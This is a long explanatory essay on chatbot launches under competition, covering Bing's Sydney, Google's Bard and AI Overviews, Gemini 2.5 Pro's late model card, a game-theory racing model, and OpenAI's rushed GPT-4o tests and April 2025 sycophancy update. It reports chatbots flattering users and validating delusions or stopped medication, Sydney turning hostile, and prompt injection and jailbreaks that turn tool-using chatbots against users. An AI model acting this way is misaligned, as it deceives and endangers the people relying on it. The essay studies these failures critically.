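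Greshake and colleagues also pointed out that language models were becoming able to call other programs. An injected instruction can make a text-only chatbot mislead its user, but it can make a chatbot that sends email or makes purchases act against the user as well. Much of the practical defence is therefore outside the model, in limits on what the product may do without the user's approval.

Developers have made jailbreaks harder since then but have not eliminated them. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of forbidden request, in every system it had tested. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in one model, but more than 7 hours in another released six months later. Companies concentrate their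 defences on biological misuse, so the improvement may be smaller elsewhere.

### Whether Microsoft could have known

Microsoft's executives argued that only public use could have exposed Sydney's behaviour. Yusuf Mehdi, the company's consumer marketing chief, said that testers could find only so much in a lab and that Microsoft did not regret the release, according to GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023). Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, said such problems were impossible to discover in the lab, Mollman reported.

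Laboratory testing could miss this behaviour, because people who test a search engine mostly search for things, and few would think to spend two hours asking it about its feelings. But Microsoft had already tried the chatbot outside the laboratory, and users in India had encountered the behaviour and described it on the company's forum.

Microsoft has not published how many people took part in the trial or how often the chatbot turned hostile. The company receives a great many complaints, so Parakhin could easily have missed one thread. Still, a trial is meant to collect such reports, and this complaint about an experimental product reached a representative who did not know what the product was. If Kokotajlo's account is right, similar reports also reached people with the authority to delay the launch, which would make the failure more serious.

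The dispute over the model affects how much Microsoft should have learned from the complaints. If the Indian trial used GPT‑4, the company had reports of essentially the same system misbehaving. If it used an older model, the complaints did not prove the new one would behave the same way, but Microsoft could still have used them to decide what to test. Staff could have held long, quarrelsome conversations with the new model, and would probably have found the fault within days. Microsoft had another reason to try this, because in 2016 it had released a chatbot on Twitter that began posting racist abuse, and had withdrawn it in less than 24 hours.

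More testing time would therefore have helped only if someone had used it to follow up the complaints. Three more months of the Indian trial would have produced more forum posts, but Microsoft had no reliable way of getting them to the right team.

The limited preview worked in that users exposed the fault within about a week, and Microsoft could respond before extending the chatbot to millions of people. The company still suffered considerable embarrassment, because the early users included journalists.

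### What the limit cost

On 17 February, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat* announced the first limits. After five turns (one question and one reply each), the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the earlier conversation from the text it gave the model. Drift depends on that earlier conversation, so clearing it let the model start each new topic from its original instructions.

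The change was quick because it required no retraining. Two days earlier Microsoft had said only that it might need a tool for refreshing the conversation. It could have imposed the same limit on launch day if anyone had connected the Indian complaints with long conversations.

The five-turn limit was also effective against the behaviour that had caused the scandal, as far as the public evidence goes. Nobody could repeat a conversation like Roose's in five turns. But Microsoft published no count of hostile replies before and after the change, and the limit did little about jailbreaks or prompt injection, which don't need a long conversation.

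Microsoft presented the five-turn limit as a small inconvenience to users. It said the vast majority found their answers within five turns and only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. If each question and each reply counts as a message, 50 messages make 25 turns, so the 1% figure leaves out conversations of 6 to 24 turns, which the limit also cut short. Someone comparing holiday destinations or working through a difficult article could easily need more than five questions, and would then have to explain everything again.

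Users objected at once, and Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* described a backlash on social media. Within five days, Microsoft acknowledged in *The new Bing and Edge* that many people wanted longer conversations back, and announced the first small increase. It also promised a setting that would let users choose between shorter, more precise answers and longer, more creative ones.

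Microsoft then raised the limits in steps. Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* reported that when the company allowed 10 turns in March, Mehdi said steady engineering progress had given it the confidence to do so. Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* recorded the next increase, which came fifteen weeks after the first limit. By September 2023, according to OnMSFT, Parakhin was saying that nobody reached 30 turns and that the limit now served mainly to slow automated use and remind people to start a new conversation when they changed the subject.

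Microsoft stopped the worst conversations ten days after the launch but needed months to make longer ones acceptable. Following OpenAI's reported advice to train the model more would have delayed the product for some or all of that time. A five-turn limit from the first day would have let Microsoft launch on schedule and lengthen conversations as the model improved, but the chatbot would have looked less impressive beside ChatGPT.

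## Google's Bard and AI Overviews: release under competition

Google faced the same pressure from ChatGPT as Microsoft, but it had started out more cautious. In 2021 it announced LaMDA, a language model built for conversation, but did not release it generally, which helped drive two of its developers to leave. Bloomberg investigated what happened next, using internal documents and interviews with 18 current and former employees. Insurance Journal republished the report as *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). The employees said Google had worried about the ethics of putting such technology into search. One recalled that even Google's engineers could struggle to get access to its most advanced models.

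In December 2022, weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google's leaders declared a "code red". According to employees, the leaders decided that the public might forgive flawed products if the company called them "experiments". On 6 February 2023, Google announced Bard, a chatbot initially based on a version of LaMDA.

Google promoted Bard with a short animation on Twitter in which someone asks what discoveries by the James Webb Space Telescope they could tell a nine-year-old about. Bard answers, among other things, that the telescope took the first pictures of a planet outside the solar system, but the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope had done so in 2004. Reuters spotted the error shortly before a Google presentation on 8 February. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost $100 billion in market value that day, and its shares fell by as much as 9%.

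Olson (2023), in *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*, linked the whole loss to the telescope error. RTÉ's *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard gets answer wrong* also blamed the presentation, which gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. Microsoft had shown a working product the day before, so investors had reasons to sell besides the error.

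Google responded that the error showed the importance of rigorous testing, "something that we're kicking off this week" with outside testers. It had therefore advertised Bard's answers before that testing began. Even without that testing, anyone checking the advertisement could have caught the error in minutes by looking up the claim.

### What Google's staff found

Google opened Bard to the public in March 2023, after asking employees to try it. One called it "a pathological liar". Another wrote that it regularly gave advice on landing a plane that would lead to a crash, and a third said its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February, an employee had posted a message asking the company not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

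Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, told reviewers in December that they might have to compromise to speed up releases. Google scored products' readiness in several categories. Gennai said child safety still needed 100%, but 80% or 85% might be enough for fairness, where the company might once have wanted 99%. In March, according to people familiar with the matter, she overruled members of her team who had judged that Bard was not ready because it could cause harm.

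Gennai replied that the decision was not hers alone. She said she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior leaders, who approved a "limited experimental launch" with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees told Bloomberg they thought the checks were sufficient and Bard was safer than its competitors. Bloomberg relied heavily on unnamed staff, some of whom may have had grievances, but Gennai herself confirmed that reviewers raised risks and that senior leaders knew of them when they approved the launch.

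Google's testers had therefore found the fault in time, but their findings could not stop the launch. During a delay, Google could have made Bard decline questions about diving or flying, which might have required only a filter. A delay without such work would have achieved little, since Google had already had LaMDA for about two years and Bard still invented facts. Bloomberg did not report that anyone had followed the dangerous advice.

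### How a joke about rocks became advice

In May 2024 Google announced that it would bring AI Overviews to everyone in the United States. The feature places a generated summary above the ordinary search results. Unlike Bard, it doesn't hold a conversation, and people who search Google see it without choosing to use a chatbot.

Within about two weeks of the release of AI Overviews, users were sharing screenshots of absurd answers. One recommended glue for keeping cheese on pizza, and another described the health benefits of eating rocks. Fortune (2024) reported that the feature also recommended running with scissors as exercise that would "improve your pores and give you strength".

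Google's explanation of these errors, *AI Overviews: About last week*, describes how the feature works. Google's ranking systems find pages relevant to the query, and a language model writes a summary from them, with links. For the question "How many rocks should I eat?", the systems found almost nothing serious, because few people had written about it. They did find a satirical article, apparently from The Onion, which a geological software company had republished on its website, and the model summarised it as though it were sincere. The glue advice came from a discussion forum, where people also post jokes.

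Google argued that AI Overviews generally do not "hallucinate", but it used the word only for things a model makes up. Users still saw false statements presented as fact. In *Some goofy results from ‘AI Overviews’ in Google Search*, Willison called gullibility a fundamental trait of all language models, and prompt injection exploits the same weakness.

Google said it had tested the feature extensively before launch, with red teaming, samples of typical queries and trials on some of its search traffic. But before the screenshots spread, practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat, so a sample of typical queries would not have included the question. Another year of the same tests would probably have missed it. A tester who turned headlines from The Onion into questions might have found the problem in an afternoon. Google did not explain what its red team had tried.

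Google made more than a dozen changes within about two weeks of the announcement. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, limited its use of satire and of forum posts that could give misleading advice, and stopped showing summaries for some kinds of queries where they had not helped. It also tightened restrictions on health queries. Google could make these changes quickly because most of them restricted which pages the model used or when a summary appeared.

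Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It said it had found content-policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries with an AI Overview. That figure covers harmful or obscene content, so an answer could be wrong without counting as a violation. It also counts each query once, however many people typed it, so it doesn't show how many people saw a bad answer.

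### The summaries two years later

Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) independently tested the feature in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, submitting 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7% of all queries and 64.7% of those written as questions. The researchers split the summaries into 98,020 claims and checked each against the pages cited for it. The cited pages contradicted or conflicted with 4.1% of the claims. The researchers found no support for another 7.0% in the text they could retrieve, though text they could not retrieve may have supported some of these claims.

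The study measured whether each claim matched its source, not whether it was true. The rocks answer would have passed because it accurately repeated a joke page. AI Overviews cited sites that were on average more credible than those in the ordinary first-page results, which suggests that silly sources were no longer the main problem. But Xu and colleagues found that a source's quality had little bearing on whether the summary represented it accurately, so choosing better pages would not stop the model from misreporting them.

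In January 2026, the Guardian showed health answers from AI Overviews to medical charities and other experts, as Search Engine Journal reports in *The Guardian: Google AI Overviews Gave Misleading Health Advice*. One answer told people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods. Anna Jewell of Pancreatic Cancer UK called this "completely incorrect" and said that following it could leave a patient too unwell for treatment. Another answer wrongly listed a pap test as a test for vaginal cancer. The mental health charity Mind found dangerous advice on psychosis and eating disorders.

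Google replied that many of the examples were incomplete screenshots, that the summaries linked to reputable sources and that the vast majority were accurate. It later told Gizmodo that its clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information was not inaccurate (*Google Pulls Some Health-Related AI Overviews as Industry Goes All-In on Healthcare*, 2026). The Guardian chose its examples, so they cannot show how often the errors occur. But even if most summaries were accurate, that would not make the advice on pancreatic cancer correct. The same search could also produce different summaries at different times, which makes a given answer hard to check afterwards.

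Google then removed the summaries for two questions about the normal range for liver tests. The summaries had given numbers without explaining that the range varies with age, sex and ethnicity, so someone with serious liver disease might have concluded that they were healthy. Android Authority's *Google removes AI Overviews results that gave 'alarming' medical advice* (2026) reported that a reworded search, "lft reference range", still brought up the same kind of answer. Google had said in 2024 that it did not simply fix queries one by one, but the change visible to people searching about liver tests was close to a query-by-query fix.

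Far less is known about the resulting harm. Menczer (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, argues that when AI-generated health guidance hurts someone, no record exists outside the platform and the user has no way to report the harm. Google may have records of the answers it showed, but it would not ordinarily learn that someone skipped a medical appointment after reading one.

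### A safety report that came after the launch

In late March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it promoted as its most capable model, without a model card (Google's term for a system card). Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, explain why critics saw this as a broken promise. Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report for every major public release that exceeded the state of the art, covering safety evaluations, limitations and adversarial testing. It made similar commitments to the G7 countries later that year and at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

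Google told Nolan and Kahn that it had tested the model before release and that the report was forthcoming. Google's six-page *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, about three weeks after the launch. Fortune reported that Kevin Bankston, of the Center for Democracy and Technology, called it "meager". Google said it was "inaccurate" to suggest that it had gone back on its commitments. It promised a fuller technical report once the model was generally available, and a longer report appeared in late June. Fortune (2025) reported that British lawmakers still accused the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that its models underwent rigorous checks, including by the UK AI Security Institute.

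Outsiders had to take Google's word for its testing for weeks while people were already using the model. The late report did not make the model less safe if Google did test it first. Google called the release a "preview", as it had called Bard an "experiment", and on that basis put off the full report even though the public already had access. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute told Nolan and Kahn that the pressure on companies to be first had grown. Newsio's *AI research takes a backseat to profits* (2025), a repost of a CNBC article, reported similar complaints from experts about the whole industry.

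### Why a race can reward less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses game theory to analyze how competition affects safety in a race to build the first very powerful AI. The paper appeared long before chatbots became a mass product.

In their model, *n* teams compete. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The larger μ is, the more the race depends on capability and the less a team can gain by cutting precautions.

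A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, or how much it minds losing. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a level of safety from which no team can gain by moving alone. If nobody knows any team's capability, including their own, that level is

*s* = μ / (*e* × *n*)

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

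If two firms have μ = 1 and *e* = 0.8, each gets 0.2 when the other succeeds. If both choose complete safety, each wins half the time and has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. If one firm then cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by about 0.008. The cut also adds a 0.01 risk of disaster in the half of cases where the firm wins, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so the firm cuts its safety, and its rival has the same reason to do so.

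The firms stop cutting precautions at *s* = 1 / (0.8 × 2) = 0.625. Success is now less likely, so winning is worth only 0.625 × 0.8 = 0.5 more than losing, and the gain and loss from a further cut of 0.01 would both be 0.005. Each firm still wins half the time, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.6 to 0.375, and the chance of disaster has risen from zero to 37.5%. Both would do better if they could agree to keep their precautions.

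Knowing more about capabilities can make this worse. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to the same values of μ and *e*.

| What each firm knows | Chance of disaster, two firms | Chance of disaster, five firms |
|---|---|---|
| No firm's capability | 38% | 75% |
| Only its own capability | 63% | 80% |
| Every firm's capability | 59% | 79% |

A firm that knows it is weak takes large risks to compensate. If every firm's capability is public, the leader always wins, but its safety depends on its lead. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead and chooses a safety level of 0.25. The second firm would have to cut its own safety to 0.05 to draw level, and winning that way would be worth 0.05 to it. If it values a safe win by the leader at 0.2, letting the leader win is worth the same, 0.25 × 0.2. The leader's maximum safety level is therefore 0.25. With a lead of 0.4, it would be 0.5.

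More competitors make the race more dangerous in nearly every version. There is an exception when each firm knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than cutting precautions. Extra firms then make it more likely that the winner is highly capable and doesn't need to take risks.

Enmity (*e*) also matters a great deal. If it falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in the two-firm example with no information, a firm gains only 0.004 from the first cut of 0.01 and still loses 0.005. So neither firm makes the cut, and the chance of disaster is zero.

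### How far the model fits chatbots

In 2023, Google's leaders accepted more risk because a rival had moved first, which is one important way the company's conduct resembles the model. Companies can also see much of what their competitors can do from released products and published test scores, and they watch each other's release dates. OpenAI allegedly timed the launch of GPT‑4o to get ahead of Google.

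But the model has one race with one winner, whereas chatbot companies release new versions every few months and several have kept large audiences. Losing one round should therefore matter less, which means a lower *e*, and going by the two-firm example, firms might then have no reason to cut safety at all. Google's leaders evidently thought more was at stake. They may have feared that users who got used to asking ChatGPT would not come back to search.

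The model also treats a disaster as a total loss for everyone. In practice, a company can correct a false answer about rocks and carry on, while a person who follows bad medical advice may not recover. Because users bear much of the harm, a company may have more reason to cut safety than the model predicts. If a failed launch still left a firm with half the value of a successful one, the loss from the first safety cut in the example would be 0.0025 instead of 0.005, while the gain would remain 0.008.

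Reputation is a reason for caution, because a bad launch hurts the company responsible and may help its rivals. Alphabet's fall in value gave Google a strong reason to check its next advertisement. But customers and investors can punish only the failures they hear about. Willison had heard that AI companies use the term "screenshot attacks" for faults whose biggest risk is an embarrassing screenshot. The advice about glue was one of these. The liver-test answers were more dangerous but much less funny, and Google withdrew them only after a newspaper had shown them to specialists.

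## GPT-4o: a one-week safety test in 2024 and a flattering update in 2025

OpenAI launched GPT‑4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google was due to present new models. The "o" stands for "omni", because the model handles speech and images as well as text. It became ChatGPT's default model and remained so for more than a year.

Journalists later learned that OpenAI had hurried some safety tests before launching GPT‑4o in 2024. Eleven months after the launch, an update to the model made ChatGPT flatter users so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The hurried tests dealt with catastrophic risks such as biological weapons, so longer testing of that kind might not have revealed that a chatbot flatters people. Still, both events involved pressure to release, and plaintiffs suing OpenAI connect them.

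### The week before the launch

In 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would rigorously test new models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Later that year it set up a "preparedness" team to develop scientific tests for catastrophic risks. GPT‑4o was the first big launch on which the team could use its new procedure.

In a July 2024 story reprinted by the Sun Journal, the Washington Post reported that testers had compressed these evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees. Three people familiar with the matter said members of the safety team had felt pressure to meet the launch date set by OpenAI's leaders, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The company had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

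A member of the preparedness team, who also spoke anonymously, gave a milder account. He agreed that the schedule had "squeezed" the tests but said a week had been enough to complete them. His team had rehearsed in the preceding weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he had also agreed with company leaders that if the evaluations turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT‑4o that the team had already tested. Lindsey Held, a spokeswoman, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features for more safety work and would allow more time in future.

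Under the fallback plan, a bad result could have changed which version OpenAI released, even if the party went ahead on the same day. But someone would have had to recognise the result as bad, and the team had already warned the internal advisers who review the scores that they would have little time. Even the team member who defended the tests recalled saying, "Let's not do it again," though nobody told the Post that the tests had missed a catastrophic danger, and many employees had expected the model to pass. The complaint was that OpenAI fixed the date first and fitted the testing in afterwards.

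Families suing OpenAI over deaths linked to GPT‑4o make a stronger accusation. One suit alleges that Sam Altman, the chief executive, moved up the deadline to compete with Google, which "made proper safety testing impossible", the Los Angeles Times (2025) reported. Tech Justice Law Project's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI planned to release the model later in 2024 until Altman learned the date of Google's event, and that he personally overruled safety staff who asked for more time. The complaint cites no direct source for either claim. Held's statement came before the lawsuits and did not address how OpenAI chose the date.

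The complaint also goes further than the Post by saying that OpenAI condensed "the testing phase" into one week, whereas the Post was describing the tests for catastrophic risks. OpenAI said it had conducted other extensive tests, inside and outside the company, but did not say how long they took.

### From six months to days

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that short tests had become normal at OpenAI. The company had spent six months testing GPT‑4 but now gave evaluators days, sometimes less than a week, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" came from someone testing a model at the time, but the Carrier complaint applies it to GPT‑4o, which OpenAI had launched almost a year earlier. OpenAI replied that it still prioritized safety, using automated tools and tests on "near final" models.

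The Financial Times report also contains better evidence that time matters. A person involved in testing GPT‑4 said that testers had discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the work, according to the Tech Justice Law Project complaint, which cites the article. If so, a one-week test would have missed them. This is one anonymous recollection, and it does not identify the capabilities, but it is plausible because testers often have to work out how to get a dangerous answer from a model before they can show that it can give one. Automated tools can run thousands of known questions overnight, but people still need time to think of new ones.

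Testing a "near final" model saves time because staff can start before training ends. A slightly earlier version is probably good enough for testing abilities such as helping someone design a pathogen, since the last adjustments are unlikely to add much knowledge of biology. But those adjustments can change the model's tone a great deal, so tests on an earlier version are a poorer guide to how the released model will respond to users.

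On 15 April, a few days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which revised its rules for severe risks. Fortune (2025) reported that a clause about competitors had drawn criticism. Under this clause, OpenAI might "adjust" its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective.

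Under this clause, one careless company could lower the standard at another, as in Armstrong and colleagues' racing model. The public announcement is a safeguard, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had changed its requirements. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether the change was safe, while it had a commercial reason to think so.

The framework tracked three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had chosen them by asking whether each risk was plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The company moved persuasion out of the framework, to handle it through the Model Spec, limits on political uses, and investigations of misuse. The framework did not mention sycophancy, so a team could have spent six months testing each model and followed it fully without checking whether ChatGPT praised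 users' bad ideas.

That limits how much of the harm in 2025 can be attributed to the rush in May 2024. OpenAI had also updated GPT‑4o several times by the following spring, so users were no longer talking to the version that the preparedness team had tested. A different allegation would give the plaintiffs a much stronger case if they could prove it. When Tech Justice Law Project (2025) announced seven lawsuits, it alleged that OpenAI had released GPT‑4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic. If it is true, the company knew of the fault before launch and could have used a delay to work on it.

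### An update that rewarded flattery

OpenAI released a new version of GPT‑4o to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. Altman wrote on X that it had improved "both intelligence and personality". Users began posting examples of the new personality almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

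Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT answered, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." Another user reported that after an hour's conversation it insisted he was a messenger from God. These are users' own reports, but OpenAI confirmed the general pattern, saying the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

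OpenAI traced the change partly to a new reward signal in post-training, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The company had good reason to try it, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users press the buttons just after reading an answer, when they can enjoy praise but can't mark down errors they don't recognise. Someone who is told that a business plan is excellent, for example, won't know for months whether it was.

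Anthropic researchers had described this weakness in a 2023 study, which Georgetown Law summarises. They tested preference models, programs that learn to predict which answers people will like, on 266 common misconceptions, such as the belief that only volcanic activity forms mountains. The models often rated a well-written answer that endorsed the user's misconception above an accurate one that contradicted it.

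Until April, a primary reward signal had limited ChatGPT's sycophancy. OpenAI has not explained what this signal measured. The update added the thumbs data and made changes involving memory and fresher training data. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it separately, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the primary signal's influence.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank reply 0.20 points more than a flattering one, and two new changes each give the flattering reply 0.12 points more.

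| What determines the reward | Lead of the frank reply |
|---|---|
| Primary signal alone | +0.20 |
| Primary signal and either change | +0.08 |
| Primary signal and both changes | −0.04 |

When a team tests each change separately, the frank reply still gets the higher reward, but when the company combines the changes, the flattering reply scores slightly higher. Over many rounds of training, even a small difference in reward can produce a large difference in behaviour. The combined model therefore needs its own test, however carefully staff have tested each change.

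OpenAI tested the combined model, but not for flattery. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, staff who examined the update after its release concluded that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. The system prompt may also have contributed. Georgetown Law reports that Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote on X that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. This would help explain why editing the prompt reduced the problem so quickly.

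### Why the checks let it through

Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them with the company's approval. They add to OpenAI's account that engineers made many versions of the April update and kept the few that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. The engineers then gave these versions to some users in A/B tests. One version, called HH inside the company, did best. Users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it each day.

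HH had passed the offline evaluations, and OpenAI said that even those of behaviour "generally looked good". None of OpenAI's launch tests measured sycophancy, although its Model Spec explicitly prohibited it.

Lack of time is a poor excuse for that gap. Anthropic developed a sycophancy evaluation in 2022, and Georgetown Law lists an Anthropic set among the tests anyone can download. Questions that test whether a model repeats the user's opinions might have missed HH's extravagant praise. But OpenAI's staff could have added a few dozen bad business plans and alarming personal decisions and compared the replies with those of the previous version, which would probably have taken days.

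The A/B test was a weak check because OpenAI had trained HH partly to win users' approval and then judged it by whether users approved. Both a more useful model and a more flattering one would do well on such a test. By choosing the version users liked best out of several, the company may have selected for flattery a second time.

OpenAI also had reason to be careful about counting users' daily returns as a success. In the autumn of 2024 it had run a month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have caused those outcomes, since people who are already lonely or unwell may talk to a chatbot more. But a rise in daily use could mean ChatGPT had become more helpful or that some people were growing dependent on it, and OpenAI could not tell which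 from the A/B test.

Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, noticed the fault when it tried HH in the last check. A member of the team told the reporters that HH had felt "off". It was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users in exaggerated language. Three employees said the team set up a channel on Slack, the company's messaging system, to discuss sycophancy.

According to the employees, OpenAI had identified sycophancy by name before the launch, but the company wrote that its experienced testers had not explicitly flagged it and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. In both accounts, OpenAI had a warning and released HH anyway because users in the A/B test liked it. OpenAI later called this "the wrong call".

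Another month of the same A/B testing would only have made the evidence for HH look stronger. OpenAI could have acted on the Model Behavior team's objection without more testing if a rule had let the team stop a launch, or at least demand an answer to its concern.

The public rejected the version within two days, even though test users had preferred it, partly because people in an A/B test usually don't know that they have a new version. After the full release, users could compare screenshots and discover that ChatGPT was calling other people geniuses too. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, whose opinions barely affect an average of ratings.

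In a staged rollout, the first groups would probably have rated HH well, as the A/B users had, and OpenAI would have released it to the next group. If staff had instead read comments from the first 1% of users, they might have found the problem while 99% still had the old version. The early testing phase that OpenAI later proposed could work this way, because volunteers would give opinions as well as clicks.

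### What the rollback restored

OpenAI decided to withdraw HH on Sunday 27 April, three days after the rollout began, and finished the rollback about two days later. It published its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, late on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that users now had an earlier version with "more balanced behavior".

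The earlier version, a late-March update known internally as GG, was also sycophantic, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying". OpenAI could have gone back further, but it did not want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback undoes every change in an update, so a company that puts more into each update gives up more when it reverses one.

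In March, Altman and other executives had already received a number of strange emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe to them. Altman asked colleagues to look into it, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the messages had put this new behaviour "on our radar". As in Microsoft's Indian trial, users had described the problem before the launch that made it widely known. This time the reports reached the chief executive, but they still did not lead to a launch test in time for HH.

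GG remained the default for hundreds of millions of people until August, more than three months after the rollback, when OpenAI released GPT‑5, a less validating default model. OpenAI had removed HH in five days, partly because its absurdity was easy to see and embarrassing. GG was milder and drew fewer jokes, but it stayed much longer and may well have done more harm. At least one of the deaths over which families are suing OpenAI occurred between the rollback and GPT‑5's release, but nobody has measured the effect of either version separately.

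### New launch rules and the end of GPT-4o

OpenAI said it would let concerns about personality block a launch and add sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It had published little about the April update because it expected users to notice only a small change, but it now wrote that there was "no such thing as a 'small' launch". It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction in training.

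Outsiders could not easily check whether OpenAI did these things. In July 2025 Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged for independent verification of them, or disclosed which benchmarks it used to decide when a new version was ready. Georgetown Law also suggested that departures from OpenAI's safety teams had contributed to the April failure. The evidence for that is thin, because the departures it lists were mostly from work on the long-term dangers of advanced AI, and the team that noticed HH's flattery was still there but lost the argument.

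OpenAI launched GPT‑5 on 7 August 2025 and removed GPT‑4o from ChatGPT at the same time. Older models disappeared from each account once it received GPT‑5, with "no deprecation period at all" (Willison, 2025). Some users found the new model cold and felt they had lost a friend. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT‑4o back for ChatGPT Plus subscribers, and by 12 August it was available again to all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* reported his pledge to give "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

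The fast rollout caused trouble here even though the new model was less sycophantic. OpenAI could easily have warned people and let them use both models for a few weeks. Bringing GPT‑4o back also had a drawback, because the people most likely to choose it were those who most liked the way it talked to them.

In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" and told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet, according to four employees who spoke to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. He said the safer version was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. How often people came back had also helped HH beat its rivals six months earlier.

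OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT‑4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, with 15 days' notice. The company said that users who still preferred the model had influenced the personality of GPT‑5.1 and GPT‑5.2, and that only 0.1% of users now chose GPT‑4o each day. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, so that could still be several hundred thousand people. The percentage also understates the model's popularity among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers.

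Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users tried to build their own versions before the deadline. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* states that business and education customers could still use GPT-4o in their own customised chatbots until 3 April 2026. OpenAI also kept it available through its API, the service that lets outside developers build OpenAI's models into their own products.

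### Sycophancy in later models

The first figures on whether OpenAI had reduced sycophancy came with GPT‑5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), quoted in the launch commentary *GPT-5s Are Alive*, reports two measurements. OpenAI first tested the models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real use and might provoke a sycophantic answer. The latest version of GPT‑4o scored 0.145 and GPT‑5's standard model scored 0.052, where lower is better. OpenAI also examined real conversations during early A/B tests of GPT‑5 and found that sycophancy had become 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

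This is a large improvement if the measurements are sound, and it suggests that GPT‑4o was still fairly sycophantic after the rollback. The figures also show that OpenAI could now detect sycophancy in an A/B test, which it could not do in April. But OpenAI wrote, ran and reported the test itself, and it called the figures from real conversations preliminary.

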